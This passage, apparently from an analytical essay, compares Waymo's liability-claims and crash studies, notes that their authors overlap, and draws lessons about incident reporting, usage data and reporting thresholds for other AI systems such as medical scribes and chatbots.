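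The claims study and the crash studies both found that Waymo's cars do much less harm than human drivers, but the crash studies count crashes regardless of fault, whereas liability claims arise mainly when the insured driver is at least partly responsible. Suppose human drivers have 20 crashes and are responsible for 10 of them, while an automated fleet has 10 over the same distance and is responsible for 2. The fleet has 50 percent fewer crashes but about 80 percent fewer liability claims. This difference in counting may explain why the 88 percent reduction in property-damage claims is so much larger than the 55 percent reduction in police-reported crashes.

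The two sources are also not independent. The reference list of *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025) credits the first claims study to Di Lillo, Gode, Zhou, Atzei, Chen and Victor. Gode, Chen and Victor also co-wrote the 7.1-million-mile crash study, and the other three worked for Swiss Re. Waymo had an interest in a favourable result, and both studies relied on its mileage data. Their agreement makes an error in the police data a less likely explanation for the findings, but it can't rule out an error in the mileage data.

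*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crashes, so it doesn't need mileage. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, they make up a smaller share of the total. The method works for every company that files under the federal order, and the paper tests different assumptions about which crashes the police would have recorded. But doubling every type of crash would leave that share unchanged, so the mix can't show whether automated driving is safer overall.

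### What carries over to other AI systems

Developers who compare other AI systems with the people those systems replace will face the same imbalance. A hospital might keep every correction to an AI scribe's notes but have no count of the mistakes doctors made when they wrote their own. The scribe could then look worse even if it made half as many errors. In driving, researchers dealt with this by comparing only outcomes that both records capture. For the scribe, those outcomes might be wrong prescriptions that reached a pharmacy. But a high threshold leaves fewer events to analyse. Waymo had about three serious crashes, compared with 78 airbag deployments.

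Developers could also add usage figures from their logs to many AI incident reports. NHTSA does not collect mileage, which makes sense for an agency looking for defects, but a forecaster would want it. NHTSA's experience with its threshold also suggests that an AI regulator changing a reporting rule could ask companies to report under both the old and new rules for a few months, so that analysts can measure the resulting break in the data.

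Other features of driving are harder to reproduce. A crash happens at a definite moment, leaves visible damage and usually involves somebody who knows about it. Even so, makers of Level 2 systems sell most of their cars to private owners and may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. A maker whose cars transmit detailed data can therefore report more crashes than a rival because it learns of more. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the data "should not be assumed to be statistically representative of all crashes". Most AI developers are closer to the Level 2 makers than to Waymo, because the harm happens to their customers, or to their customers' customers, where the developers can't see it.

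The 30-second rule would not transfer well either. It lets a car company report a crash without first establishing that the software caused it. This works because few crashes happen by coincidence within 30 seconds of an automated system driving the car. A similar rule for chatbots might cover any injury within a day of a conversation. But if a tenth of the population used a chatbot on a given day, about a tenth of all injuries would qualify even if chatbots never hurt anyone.
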